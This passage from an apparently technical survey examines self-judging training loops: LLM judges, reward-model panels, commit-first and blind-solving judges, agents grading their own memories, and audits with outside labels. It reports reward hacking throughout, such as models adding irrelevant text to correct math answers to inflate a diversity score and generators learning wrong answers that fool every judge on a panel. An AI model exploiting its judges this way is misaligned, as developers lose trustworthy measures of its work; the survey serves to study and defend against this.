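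If a real example turns up, it still has to outscore the best of the mislabelled ones. The judge labels 99 per cent of the stories correctly, yet nearly all the candidates for this cell are mislabelled. Cells for rare kinds of story are the most vulnerable, and they are a major reason to run such a search.

In the poetry experiment, GPT-4 probably misclassified a three-line poem as a romantic sonnet, which normally has fourteen lines, and rated it 7 out of 10. Using GPT-4 to both write and classify the poems also didn't guarantee that the classification matched the requested form. When the prompt asked for a limerick, GPT-4 sometimes wrote several five-line verses and then classified the result as a hymn.

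A text can also reach a neutral cell by contradicting itself, which can leave the judge as uncertain about sentiment as a balanced view would. One stored opinion near the middle of the scale opened by expressing both a liking for vegetables and a dislike of them, and kept contradicting itself. It still scored 0.99 for quality, because the quality question asked only whether the text was about liking vegetables and gave reasons, not whether it was repetitive or contradictory.

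Labels can also change with the judging prompt. Bradley and colleagues added eight labelled examples to the prompt that asked about a story's genre. The average human rating of the resulting stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but agreement between the judge and human readers about genre fell from 80 to 57 per cent. The samples are small, but they suggest that changing the prompt can improve the stories while making the archive's labels less accurate.

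### Differences that the axes miss

Each cell keeps one candidate, so the search discards any variety that its axes don't measure. If the axes are genre and ending, a first-person romance and a third-person romance with similar endings compete for the same cell, and the search keeps only one.

A poorly chosen axis can also make stories worse. Bradley and colleagues tried an axis that ran from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician. The stories varied along it as required, but many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would care about.

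Each added axis spreads the search over more cells. With ten divisions on each axis, two axes make 100 cells and three make 1,000. A search of 2,000 steps over three axes would average two candidates per cell, too few to improve quality much.

Bradley and colleagues reduced this drawback by starting with one axis and adding another halfway through. The final QD score was close to that of a search using both axes from the start, and the best single story usually scored higher. But the researchers chose both axes in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could find the missing axis itself.

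### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

A diversity measure can also reward differences that nobody wants. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to give answers that were good and different from one another, in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. A small embedding model measured diversity, so this wasn't a self-judging loop, but it shows how training can exploit such a measure.

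For each question, the generator wrote *k* answers, and the embedding model represented each one as a vector of length 1. Let *L* be the table of similarities between these vectors, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Apart from a KL penalty, training maximised

sum of the answers' rewards + α log det(*L* + *I*).

Here α is the weight given to diversity, *I* is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant, which grows as the answers become less alike. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 4 − *s*², which is 3 if the answers are identical and 4 if they are unrelated.

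On school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues first rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one case it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then began a multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

Two correct solutions to the same problem are usually similar, but adding a different irrelevant ending to each makes them less similar. If the endings reduce the similarity from 0.95 to 0.3, the logarithm of the determinant rises from 1.13 to 1.36, while the reward for correctness stays the same.

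The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the answer's similarity to the question. The model then added irrelevant text on a related subject. After correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it started a new problem about walking his dog. The behaviour stopped when a separate reward model scored the whole answer instead of only the final number. In a self-judging loop, the model that wrote the padding would also have to recognise it when scoring quality.

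Some measures also give high diversity scores to answers that fall into only a few distant clusters. With ordinary reward training, a model asked to recommend a city to visit chose Tokyo 97 times out of 100. When training rewarded the average distance between answers, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations.

Four answers form six pairs. If two answers are New Orleans and two are Asheville, four of those pairs contain different cities and the other two have a distance of zero. This set still has a greater average distance than four different cities if New Orleans and Asheville are more than 1.5 times as far apart as those four are from one another on average. The determinant penalises duplicates more strongly. Training with it produced 11 different cities, but 45 of the 100 answers were still Budapest.

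### Can a model judge what is new or interesting?

A search without fixed axes needs another way to decide which differences matter. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model which traits a person would care about. They cite *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, which relies on the idea that foundation models contain human notions of what is interesting. A model that chose the axes, labelled the candidates and scored their quality would define success as well as measure it, so nothing inside the search would reveal a trait the model had left out.

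Searches for computer programs often test only whether a new program differs meaningfully from an existing one. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) has a model decide this, using a prompt adapted from Lange and colleagues (2026). The prompt tells the model to ignore renamed variables, formatting and comments, but to consider changes to numerical settings that could affect performance. A single number can matter a great deal in an optimisation problem, but under this rule a search might also satisfy the judge by trying new numbers in the same algorithm.

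*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses a model's judgment as the main measure of success in an evolutionary search. It acknowledges that such a search could produce solutions that merely suit the judge's biases. It reports that specifying the problem carefully made selection stable and effective, but stability alone doesn't rule out such solutions.

Human ratings provide a better test. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the diversity of answers from an ordinary model and one they had trained for diversity, and checked its scores against human scores on 18 prompts. On most prompts, both sets of scores favoured the model trained for diversity. The researchers call the scores highly correlated, but the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.4. The check therefore supports the overall finding that the trained model's answers are more diverse better than it supports the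 judge's scores on individual prompts.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tested several measures of novelty against human ratings before using them to study AI agents that build machine-learning systems. GPT-5 used the same five-point scale as the human raters to assess how much an attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones.

It was harder to judge whether an attempt was new compared with human work, because GPT-5 couldn't read every solution on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. A language model first summarised all the code, so that differences in coding style wouldn't look like new ideas. An embedding model then found the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 compared the attempt only with those. An old idea will still look new if the search misses its closest match.

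Model judges of research ideas have done poorly when checked against humans. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), human experts preferred research questions anchored in real authors' work, while model judges preferred GPT-5.5's best-of-five questions. The experts objected to narrow questions, which can be new simply because nobody has bothered to ask them. The judges tended to miss this narrowness, and a measure of similarity to earlier papers didn't capture it either.

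*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judge models on human ideas whose novelty peer reviewers had commented on, and on model-written ideas produced in a way likely to make them less original. Small changes to the judging prompt changed accuracy a lot, especially when the comparison included model-written ideas, which make up nearly all the candidates in a self-judging search.

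## Would a stronger judge, a different judge or a panel solve the problem?

If a generator and its judge share blind spots, an obvious remedy is to use a judge with different ones. If the judge has separate weights, training the generator also doesn't change the judge, though the generator can still learn to exploit its flaws. A panel should make this harder, since an answer would have to exploit flaws in several judges at once.

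### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested panels in a set-up modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

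In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, using the panel's lowest score or penalised mean showed no over-optimisation. Using the plain mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken member can pull up the average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

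Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then used human preferences to train five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but two reward models built on different pretrained models picked different best answers from 16 candidates more than half the time.

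Panels benefited from this variety. In one best-of-n comparison on summaries, a larger reward model rated the samples picked by a single reward model above the generator's ordinary output 85.3 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.3 per cent for a panel whose members shared the same pretraining and 90 per cent for a panel whose members didn't.

However, some exploits worked on every panel member. About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly half of the answers after training against the panel. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims is harder to fault. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that panel members disagree usefully about borderline answers, but can all make the same mistake on answers far from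 their training data.

### Nine judges, two votes

How much a panel helps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose *J* judges each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in their mean score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) / *J*.

This equals the variance that *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges would produce, and that number of judges is often called the panel's effective size.

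The estimate that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The formula gives an effective size of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On 51 of roughly 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

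Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that a panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5. They also had judges choose among 32 answers that a very small generator wrote to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 was correct on about 37 per cent of the problems. Choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer on 10 per cent of the problems, and choosing by the best single judge's score did so on 7.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

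The panel beat the average performance of its members working alone by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced the inflation of the winner's score. But no other way of combining the scores, including two that account for correlated errors, chose detectably better answers than the plain mean.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that agreement between judges can't establish that they are right. Suppose three judges all give an essay 8 out of 10. The essay may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all three may overrate it by 3 points. The scores are the same either way, so nothing computed from them alone can distinguish the two cases, and a penalty for disagreement would be zero in both.

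### Other judges and Zhou's wrong answers

A judge from another model family may still reject answers that a generator has learned to write for its own judge. Zhou tested this on the Qwen model whose accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent when it was trained on its own verdicts. Several judges not used in the training scored the model's answers from before and after it. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of answers accepted before and after training.

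| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the model's own judge) | 65, 91 | 96, 97 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48, 57 | 75, 65 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76, 92 | 97, 97 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57, 77 | 95, 93 |
| Qwen (4 billion), Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44, 55 | 75, 64 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, including the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which is more than three times the size of the generator. In the mildest of three runs, the unanimous panel still passed 55 per cent of them, barely fewer than Llama alone. The panel's average over all three runs was 65 per cent. Keeping only the answers that the panel accepted would have raised accuracy from 21 to 31 per cent before training, but only from 20 to 23 per cent afterwards.

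Llama's small rise from 48 to 57 per cent reflects only part of its decline in telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Slightly more than half of the decline came from accepting fewer correct answers than before.

The same thing happened with the families reversed. When Gemma trained on its own verdicts, Qwen initially accepted 35 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers. This share rose to 62 and 64 per cent in two runs where Gemma's own acceptance rate also rose, but fell to 31 per cent in a run where it didn't. The increase therefore came from optimisation against Gemma, not simply from further training.

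Zhou then made the panel's unanimous approval the training reward. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, with no change in accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56 to 85 per cent, a larger increase than after ordinary self-training. This comparison is rough because the panel runs used a smaller test sample. The Qwen judge also came from the same model family as one panel member, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from families not on the panel.

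Using Llama alone as the training judge left a judge-truth gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the self-judge on a sample of the same size. Changing the judge did reduce the gap, though Llama was also stricter than Qwen before any training.

Panels look better when nobody has optimised against them. When a small Qwen model wrote programs without being trained against the judges, three judges individually accepted 26, 45 and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. All three judges accepted the same faulty program in only 16 per cent of cases, though this was more than twice the 7 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

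### Can any voting rule avoid the shared blind spot?

Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule could solve the problem. Judges that score a finished answer all respond to how plausible it looks, which Zhou represents as a single number *s*. Zhou assumes that each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer never falls as *s* rises, and that the judges' verdicts are independent for a given *s*.

A voting rule is *monotone* if an extra vote in favour can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone. Under these assumptions, the chance that a panel using any monotone rule accepts a wrong answer also never falls as *s* rises. Training that makes wrong answers look more plausible therefore tends to raise every such panel's false-positive rate.

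Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look clumsy and half look polished, and each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of the clumsy ones and 80 per cent of the polished ones. One judge alone accepts 50 per cent of all the wrong answers. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5 per cent. In fact they accept

½ × 0.2³ + ½ × 0.8³ = 0.26,

or 26 per cent, because they tend to make their mistakes on the same answers. If training then makes every wrong answer look polished, the unanimous panel accepts 51 per cent. A majority vote accepts 90 per cent, which is worse than the 80 per cent that a single judge accepts.

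Zhou's measurements fit part of this account. After training, each pair of judges had positively correlated verdicts on wrong answers (0.29 to 0.38). All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers (55 per cent), whereas independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would all have accepted about 497 (47 per cent). Correlation therefore explains only 8 of the panel's 55 percentage points, compared with 20 of 44 before training. The panel failed mainly because each judge had become easy to fool. But training against Qwen's verdicts alone also made Gemma much easier to fool, which is evidence of a shared weakness.

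The assumption that both judges share a single scale of plausibility is more doubtful. If Llama penalised some of the features that Qwen rewarded, making an answer more plausible to Qwen could make it less plausible to Llama. Llama's smaller rise and its falling acceptance of correct answers suggest that the two judges apply slightly different standards.

A unanimous panel can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member, so the argument also doesn't imply that the panel's false-positive rate must become high. If one judge rejected nine in ten of even the most polished wrong answers, the panel would pass at most one in ten of them. Zhou accepts that such a judge would solve the problem, but doubts that a judge can do this by scoring plausibility.

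### Answering before judging

A judge can instead work out its own answer and compare it with the candidate's, but simply asking it to do so wasn't enough. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to solve each problem independently and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers after training.

Zhou then tried *commit-first* judging, in which the judge had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, and the candidate counted as accepted only if the two answers matched. The judge now accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate throughout. Llama's false-positive rate also fell, to 3.5 per cent.

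*Blind solving*, which hides the candidate until the judge has finished its own solution, gave almost the same result. On the full test set, the Qwen judge accepted 97 per cent of correct answers and about 1 per cent of wrong ones, both before and after training. Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate normally sways the judge's own solution, and that committing to an answer prevents this.

The low false-positive rate follows from a short argument. Suppose the candidate is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case its own answer is wrong too. Therefore

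false-positive rate ≤ the judge's error rate on questions that the generator got wrong.

The Qwen judge solved 93 per cent of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7 per cent. The measured rate is lower because two wrong answers rarely coincide. The limit depends on the judge's error rate while judging, so using its error rate when working alone assumes that the candidate solution doesn't influence its answer.

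Blind solving also worked as a training reward. Over three Qwen runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In three Gemma runs with Qwen as the blind solver, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5 per cent. The reward prevented inflation, but mathematical accuracy stayed roughly flat.

These results depend on an unusual arrangement: the generator and the judge were the same model, but the generator's reasoning was suppressed. The generator was right far less often than the judge, which could solve 93 per cent of the problems. A developer with such a judge could simply use its answers. If the generator could reason equally well, it would make far fewer mistakes, but the judge would repeat a larger share of them, as with the leap-year rule.

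Extra reasoning may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma runs, the blind solver had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tried it on the programming problems from the best-of-16 experiment by having the judge sketch its own algorithm first. The gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion, most likely because the smaller judge was comparing programs with its own faulty solutions.

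The guarantee needs answers that a system can match exactly. Two correct programs may look quite different, so the judge has to decide whether a candidate agrees with its sketch, and it can get this wrong. An essay or a piece of advice has no single final answer to match. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

### When an agent remembers its own grades

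Some AI agents learn from experience without changing their weights. They store each task, their answer and a score, then retrieve similar cases when a new task arrives. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that grade themselves because they usually have no correct answer to check against.

Asadolahi and colleagues call the resulting problem the *Echo Gap*. Wrong answers receive inflated scores, and those with the most inflated scores influence later work the most. If the agent retrieves memories by score, inflation makes it retrieve wrong ones more often. If it retrieves them by similarity alone, inflation doesn't change which memories it retrieves, but it may rely more on the wrong ones.

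On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54 per cent. The researchers didn't check correctness in the same way for every model, so these figures show that the problem is common but can't be used to rank the models.

They measured the feedback in a second experiment, where an agent wrote database queries for 1,534 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that checks each query by running it. The agent approved 90 per cent of its correct queries and 76 per cent of its wrong ones. It got 32 per cent of questions wrong when the retrieved memories contained no wrongly approved queries, and 61 per cent wrong when they contained only wrongly approved queries.

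If *e* is the agent's error rate, the share of approved memories that are wrong is

0.76*e* / (0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*)).

At an error rate of 32 per cent, the expected share of bad memories is 28 per cent. But those bad memories raise the error rate, which adds more bad memories. The measured increase in errors was about 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of bad memories. Repeating the calculation with that increase gives shares of 39, 43 and 44 per cent, and the share settles at 45. The actual share was 42 per cent.

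This agreement supports the idea of a feedback loop, but doesn't prove that bad memories caused all the extra errors. The agent retrieves memories of similar questions, and a question that resembles several past failures may be hard for the same reason they were. However, the relationship also held within each of the easy, moderate and hard groups, so differences in difficulty between the groups can't fully explain it.

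### Stronger judges against retrieved evidence

Asadolahi and colleagues tested several verifiers on 300 factual memories that Haiku had graded. They wanted a verifier whose scores track the truth and whose errors don't resemble those in the original self-grades. They call these two requirements the *Error-Independence Assumption*.

The reason for the second requirement is easy to derive. Let *b* be the error in a stored grade and ν the error in the verifier's score. Moving the grade a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's score leaves an error of (1 − α)*b* + αν. Now write ν = β*b* + η, where β measures how far the verifier repeats the self-grade's error and η is unrelated to *b*. The variance of the remaining error is

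(1 − α(1 − β))² Var(*b*) + α² Var(η).

If β is 1, the original error doesn't shrink at all, and η only adds noise. If β is below 1, the best choice of α removes this share of the original variance:

(1 − β)² / ((1 − β)² + Var(η)/Var(*b*)).

Suppose η has half the variance of *b*. A verifier that repeats none of the self-grade's error (β = 0) can remove 67 per cent of the variance, while one with β = 0.8 can remove only 7 per cent.

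In the table, *echo* is the correlation between the verifier's errors and those of the self-grades, and *truth* is the correlation between the verifier's scores and correctness. The last column shows how much the correlation between stored scores and correctness changed, from an initial 0.22, after each verifier lowered the scores it judged doubtful.

| Verifier | Echo | Truth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
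| Haiku, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, told to look for faults | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Verifier using retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Within the GPT family, the larger judges correlated better with the truth but also repeated more of Haiku's errors, even though a different company built Haiku. Averaging all three judges was no better than using GPT-5.4 alone. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to find the best possible weighting, the panel's correlation with the truth reached only 0.42. When all three judges agreed, they were right 21 per cent of the time.

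The verifier that consulted retrieved evidence did far better than any of them. It lowered the scores of 123 memories that Haiku had marked as correct, and all 123 were wrong. Lowering 123 scores at random made the scores less accurate.

The size of this advantage partly reflects the task. A retrieved document that states the fact in question is close to an answer key, while the GPT judges had only what they learned in training. The result is good evidence that new information helped more than a stronger judge did, but a stronger judge with the same documents might have done better still. Haiku had marked only 15 correct answers as correct, so the verifier's perfect record on those is based on very few cases.

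Asadolahi and colleagues say they prove that their independence requirement is *necessary*, but their derivation doesn't show this. A verifier can help whenever β is below 1, though perhaps only slightly. GPT-5.4 didn't meet the requirement but still improved the scores in 94 per cent of statistical resamples.

On the database task, the researchers used evidence that was easier to obtain. They lowered a query's stored grade if it crashed, timed out, gave different results when run twice or returned nothing useful. They also lowered it if the query searched for a name or value that didn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another memory. None of these checks requires the correct answer. Across the available runs, 90 per cent of the queries the checks flagged were wrong, compared with about 46 per cent of all queries.

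The agent answered 52.4 per cent of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory and 56.9 per cent with the corrected grades. The correction improved accuracy in both runs, by 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points. None of the agents on this task used a stronger judge or a panel, so the direct comparison of those options with retrieved evidence covers only factual questions.

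## How much outside evidence does a self-judging loop need?

An *external anchor* is evidence of quality that depends on neither the generator nor the judge, such as retrieved documents, test runs, answer keys or human ratings. Developers can use an anchor for an *audit*, comparing it with the judge's verdicts and keeping the result out of training. They can also use it for a *correction*, feeding it into the loop by replacing some of the judge's scores or retraining the judge.

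### Why one set of evidence can't do both jobs

An anchor used in training becomes another proxy, because the generator is optimised against it. Chen and Pan saw this with their outside panel of three image-scoring models. When the panel scored every image during training, its average score rose by 1.39 on a standardised scale, but the result on the GenEval benchmark rose only from 49.5 to 51.5. When the panel scored one image in sixteen, its average score rose by only 0.34, but GenEval reached 60.2. Choosing between the two runs by panel score would therefore have selected the model that did worse on GenEval.

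A sound answer key is harder to fool, but training on its questions makes it unreliable for auditing, because the model can learn those particular answers. Even using the key only to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) somewhat inflates the chosen checkpoint's score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each answers about half of 300 questions correctly. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring checkpoint will on average appear about 5 points better than it is. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks therefore needs a second set of questions to measure the chosen model's accuracy.

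### What to measure at each checkpoint

The basic audit uses questions with a held-out answer key. Zhou took the key from a different source and never showed it to the judge. At each checkpoint, the current generator writes new answers, and the developer records the generator's accuracy and the judge's error rates. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, at the start and end of training. They also suggest tracking how often at least one of several attempts is correct, since average accuracy can hold steady while the model loses the ability to solve some problems.

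If the judge shares weights with the generator, the audit also needs a fixed probe, such as Chen and Pan's pairs of good and bad images. The developer labels the probe before training and has the judge score it again at each checkpoint to detect changes in the judge. The probe can't replace the first check, because a judge can stay accurate on old outputs while becoming unreliable on new ones.

The highest-scoring answers need a separate sample. If a loop keeps the top 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 400 will contain only about four of them. In the story experiments, people stopped agreeing with the judge in a similarly narrow top band. Wolf and colleagues found a related problem when they compared the full distribution of a reward model's scores with that of the gold scores. The two distributions moved apart again when the generator was far from its starting point, and the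 average scores did not fully show this.

### How many labels an audit takes

Suppose a judge accepts 65 per cent of wrong answers at the start of training, and a developer wants to notice if this rises to 75 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance (the *power*) of detecting a real rise. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of wrong answers needed at each checkpoint is approximately

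*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325.

Only wrong answers count towards this number, so the total depends on how often the model is right.

| Rise in false-positive rate | Wrong answers needed | Total if 20% are correct | Total if 90% are correct |
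|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1,370 | 1,720 | 13,700 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 325 | 410 | 3,250 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 70 | 90 | 700 |

A more accurate model takes more work to audit because its mistakes are rarer. The extra work is only computation if there is an answer key, but it may be the largest cost of the audit if human raters have to do the checking.

The formula assumes independent answers, so multiple answers to one question count for less. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, eight answers carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. The developer would need about 1,530 wrong answers instead of 325, so collecting one answer to each of many questions is better.

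Repeated testing also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.25 per cent level brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent, but raises the number of wrong answers needed from 325 to about 620.

A fixed probe needs fewer labelled texts, because the judge scores the same texts each time and only changed verdicts matter. Suppose a judge switches from rejecting to accepting on 12 per cent of the wrong answers in the probe, and from accepting to rejecting on 2 per cent. About 110 texts would be enough to detect this ten-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, and their labels remain valid for the whole run.

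### Outside scores for one image in sixteen

Chen and Pan's correction starts by separating the judge from the generator after 250 steps, when they lock a copy of the generator's weights to use as the judge. Until then, the two share weights, because a judge frozen at the very start soon goes out of date. Locking removed 89 per cent of the extra damage that sharing caused, but the generator could still exploit the locked judge's mistakes, and its GenEval score still fell.

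To counter this exploitation, the outside panel scores one in sixteen of the images. Each training step produces twelve images, which the system scores with both the locked judge and the current shared weights. It treats a large difference between the two as a sign that the judge's standard is drifting. In the quarter of steps with the largest differences, it sends the panel the three images that the current weights score furthest above the locked judge's scores.

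The panel's scores replace the judge's on those images. The system also fits a line that predicts the judge's error from the difference between the two internal scores, and uses it to adjust the scores of images the panel hasn't seen. In a further change, the locked judge scores several noisy copies of each image, so an image has to match the prompt under varied conditions to score well.

| Source of the reward | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
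|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 76.9 | none |
| Locked judge alone | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge, panel on 1/16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.64 |
| The same, with noisy copies | 58.5 | 80.5 | 2.88 |
| The same, with targeted panel scores | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
| Full method, panel on 1/32 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 2.72 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter judge on every image | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.38 |

Adding outside scores, even without targeting, produced most of the recovery. Targeting helped more when outside scores were scarcer. The full method also raised the GenEval score of Show-o2, the second image generator, from 73.0 to 79.2, while a locked judge alone lowered it to 69.4.

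A KL penalty was not a substitute for outside evidence. Penalties weak enough for the generator to learn still let the panel's score fall well beyond the tolerance Chen and Pan had set, and stronger ones suppressed learning.

One image in sixteen after the first 250 steps of a 2,000-step run comes to about 1,300 images. People could rate that many, though training would have to wait for their ratings. Chen and Pan used other models as anchors and measured the recovery with automatic benchmarks, so their result is strong evidence about prompt following but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

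### Labelled examples for a judge that keeps changing

Dash and colleagues kept the judge's weights shared with the generator and tried to keep its standards from changing by mixing two kinds of judging practice into the generator's training. *Gold examples* are responses with known labels for each checklist item. *Replay examples* are the generator's current responses, labelled by the judge's own repeated votes. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes, and as failed if at most 37.5 per cent are. The method excludes items in between from this training set.

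A penalty then discourages the judge from approving too much. If a response fails any item, the update lowers the probability of a yes on every item of that response that received a yes vote. Some of those votes may have been right, so too strong a penalty makes the judge reject good work.

The original model scored 73.9 per cent on IFEval. After 100 steps, the model trained with gold examples and a strong penalty scored 74.8, and the one trained with a weaker penalty scored 75.6. Adding replay examples raised the score to 76.3, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0. A single score on 541 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.9 points, so the ranking of these variants is uncertain.

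The unprotected run had fallen to 55.1 per cent, but only by step 400. The protected runs therefore show an early gain, but they don't establish that the safeguards would have prevented the later collapse. All four variants also included gold examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the safeguards work without outside labels.

Using a better judge had a larger effect. The generator scored 82.4 per cent after 200 steps with a separate 20-billion-parameter model as judge, and 87.2 per cent with a program that checked the requirements. A developer who has a reliable outside judge would give up much of the possible gain by using the protected self-judge instead.

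### How often the outside check has to come

The necessary amount of outside evidence depends on how profitable the judge's mistakes are. Suppose an exploit always earns a reward of 1 from the judge and 0 from an outside check, and that the outside check scores a random share *f* of answers. The exploit then earns 1 − *f* on average. If an honest attempt is correct with probability *a*, and the judge marks honest attempts accurately, it earns *a* on average. The exploit stops paying only when

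*f* > 1 − *a*.

A model that is right half the time needs outside checks on more than half of its answers, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time needs them on more than a tenth. These figures come from a simple calculation that leaves out how training compares answers with one another. Chen and Pan's results suggest that a judge whose verdicts are only somewhat wrong, rather than completely wrong, may need fewer checks.

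Results in Gupta and Joshi's survey show a similar range. When Egashira and colleagues experimented with an exploitable checker, a trusted check every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the word that triggered the false acceptance.

Choosing which problems to check can reduce how much outside evidence the loop needs. The survey reports that in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), correct labels for 20 per cent of problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a majority vote proposed an answer, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had to confirm it. For one model, this gave an average score of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the correct answers.

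An anchor doesn't have to be very accurate if the system uses it cautiously. Liao and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, used a tool-based checker, and only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers it approved were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in a majority vote still improved on ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the checker rejected made the results worse.

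### Fresh labels for a fresh judge

New labels on the generator's current answers can update a judge that has gone out of date. Wolf and colleagues used comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round, so four rounds took about 4,000. After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the generator had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, they stayed positive at that distance, however the researchers combined the labels.

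Restarting the generator from its original weights in each round was the most reliable choice. When the generator continued from its latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even with an updated judge. New labels can improve the judge without undoing what the generator has already learned from the old judge. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any real improvement.

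### A judge of mathematical proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-judging system for proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough, built using outside labels. The researchers collected 17,503 problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of these as 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a judge to predict these marks, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians'.

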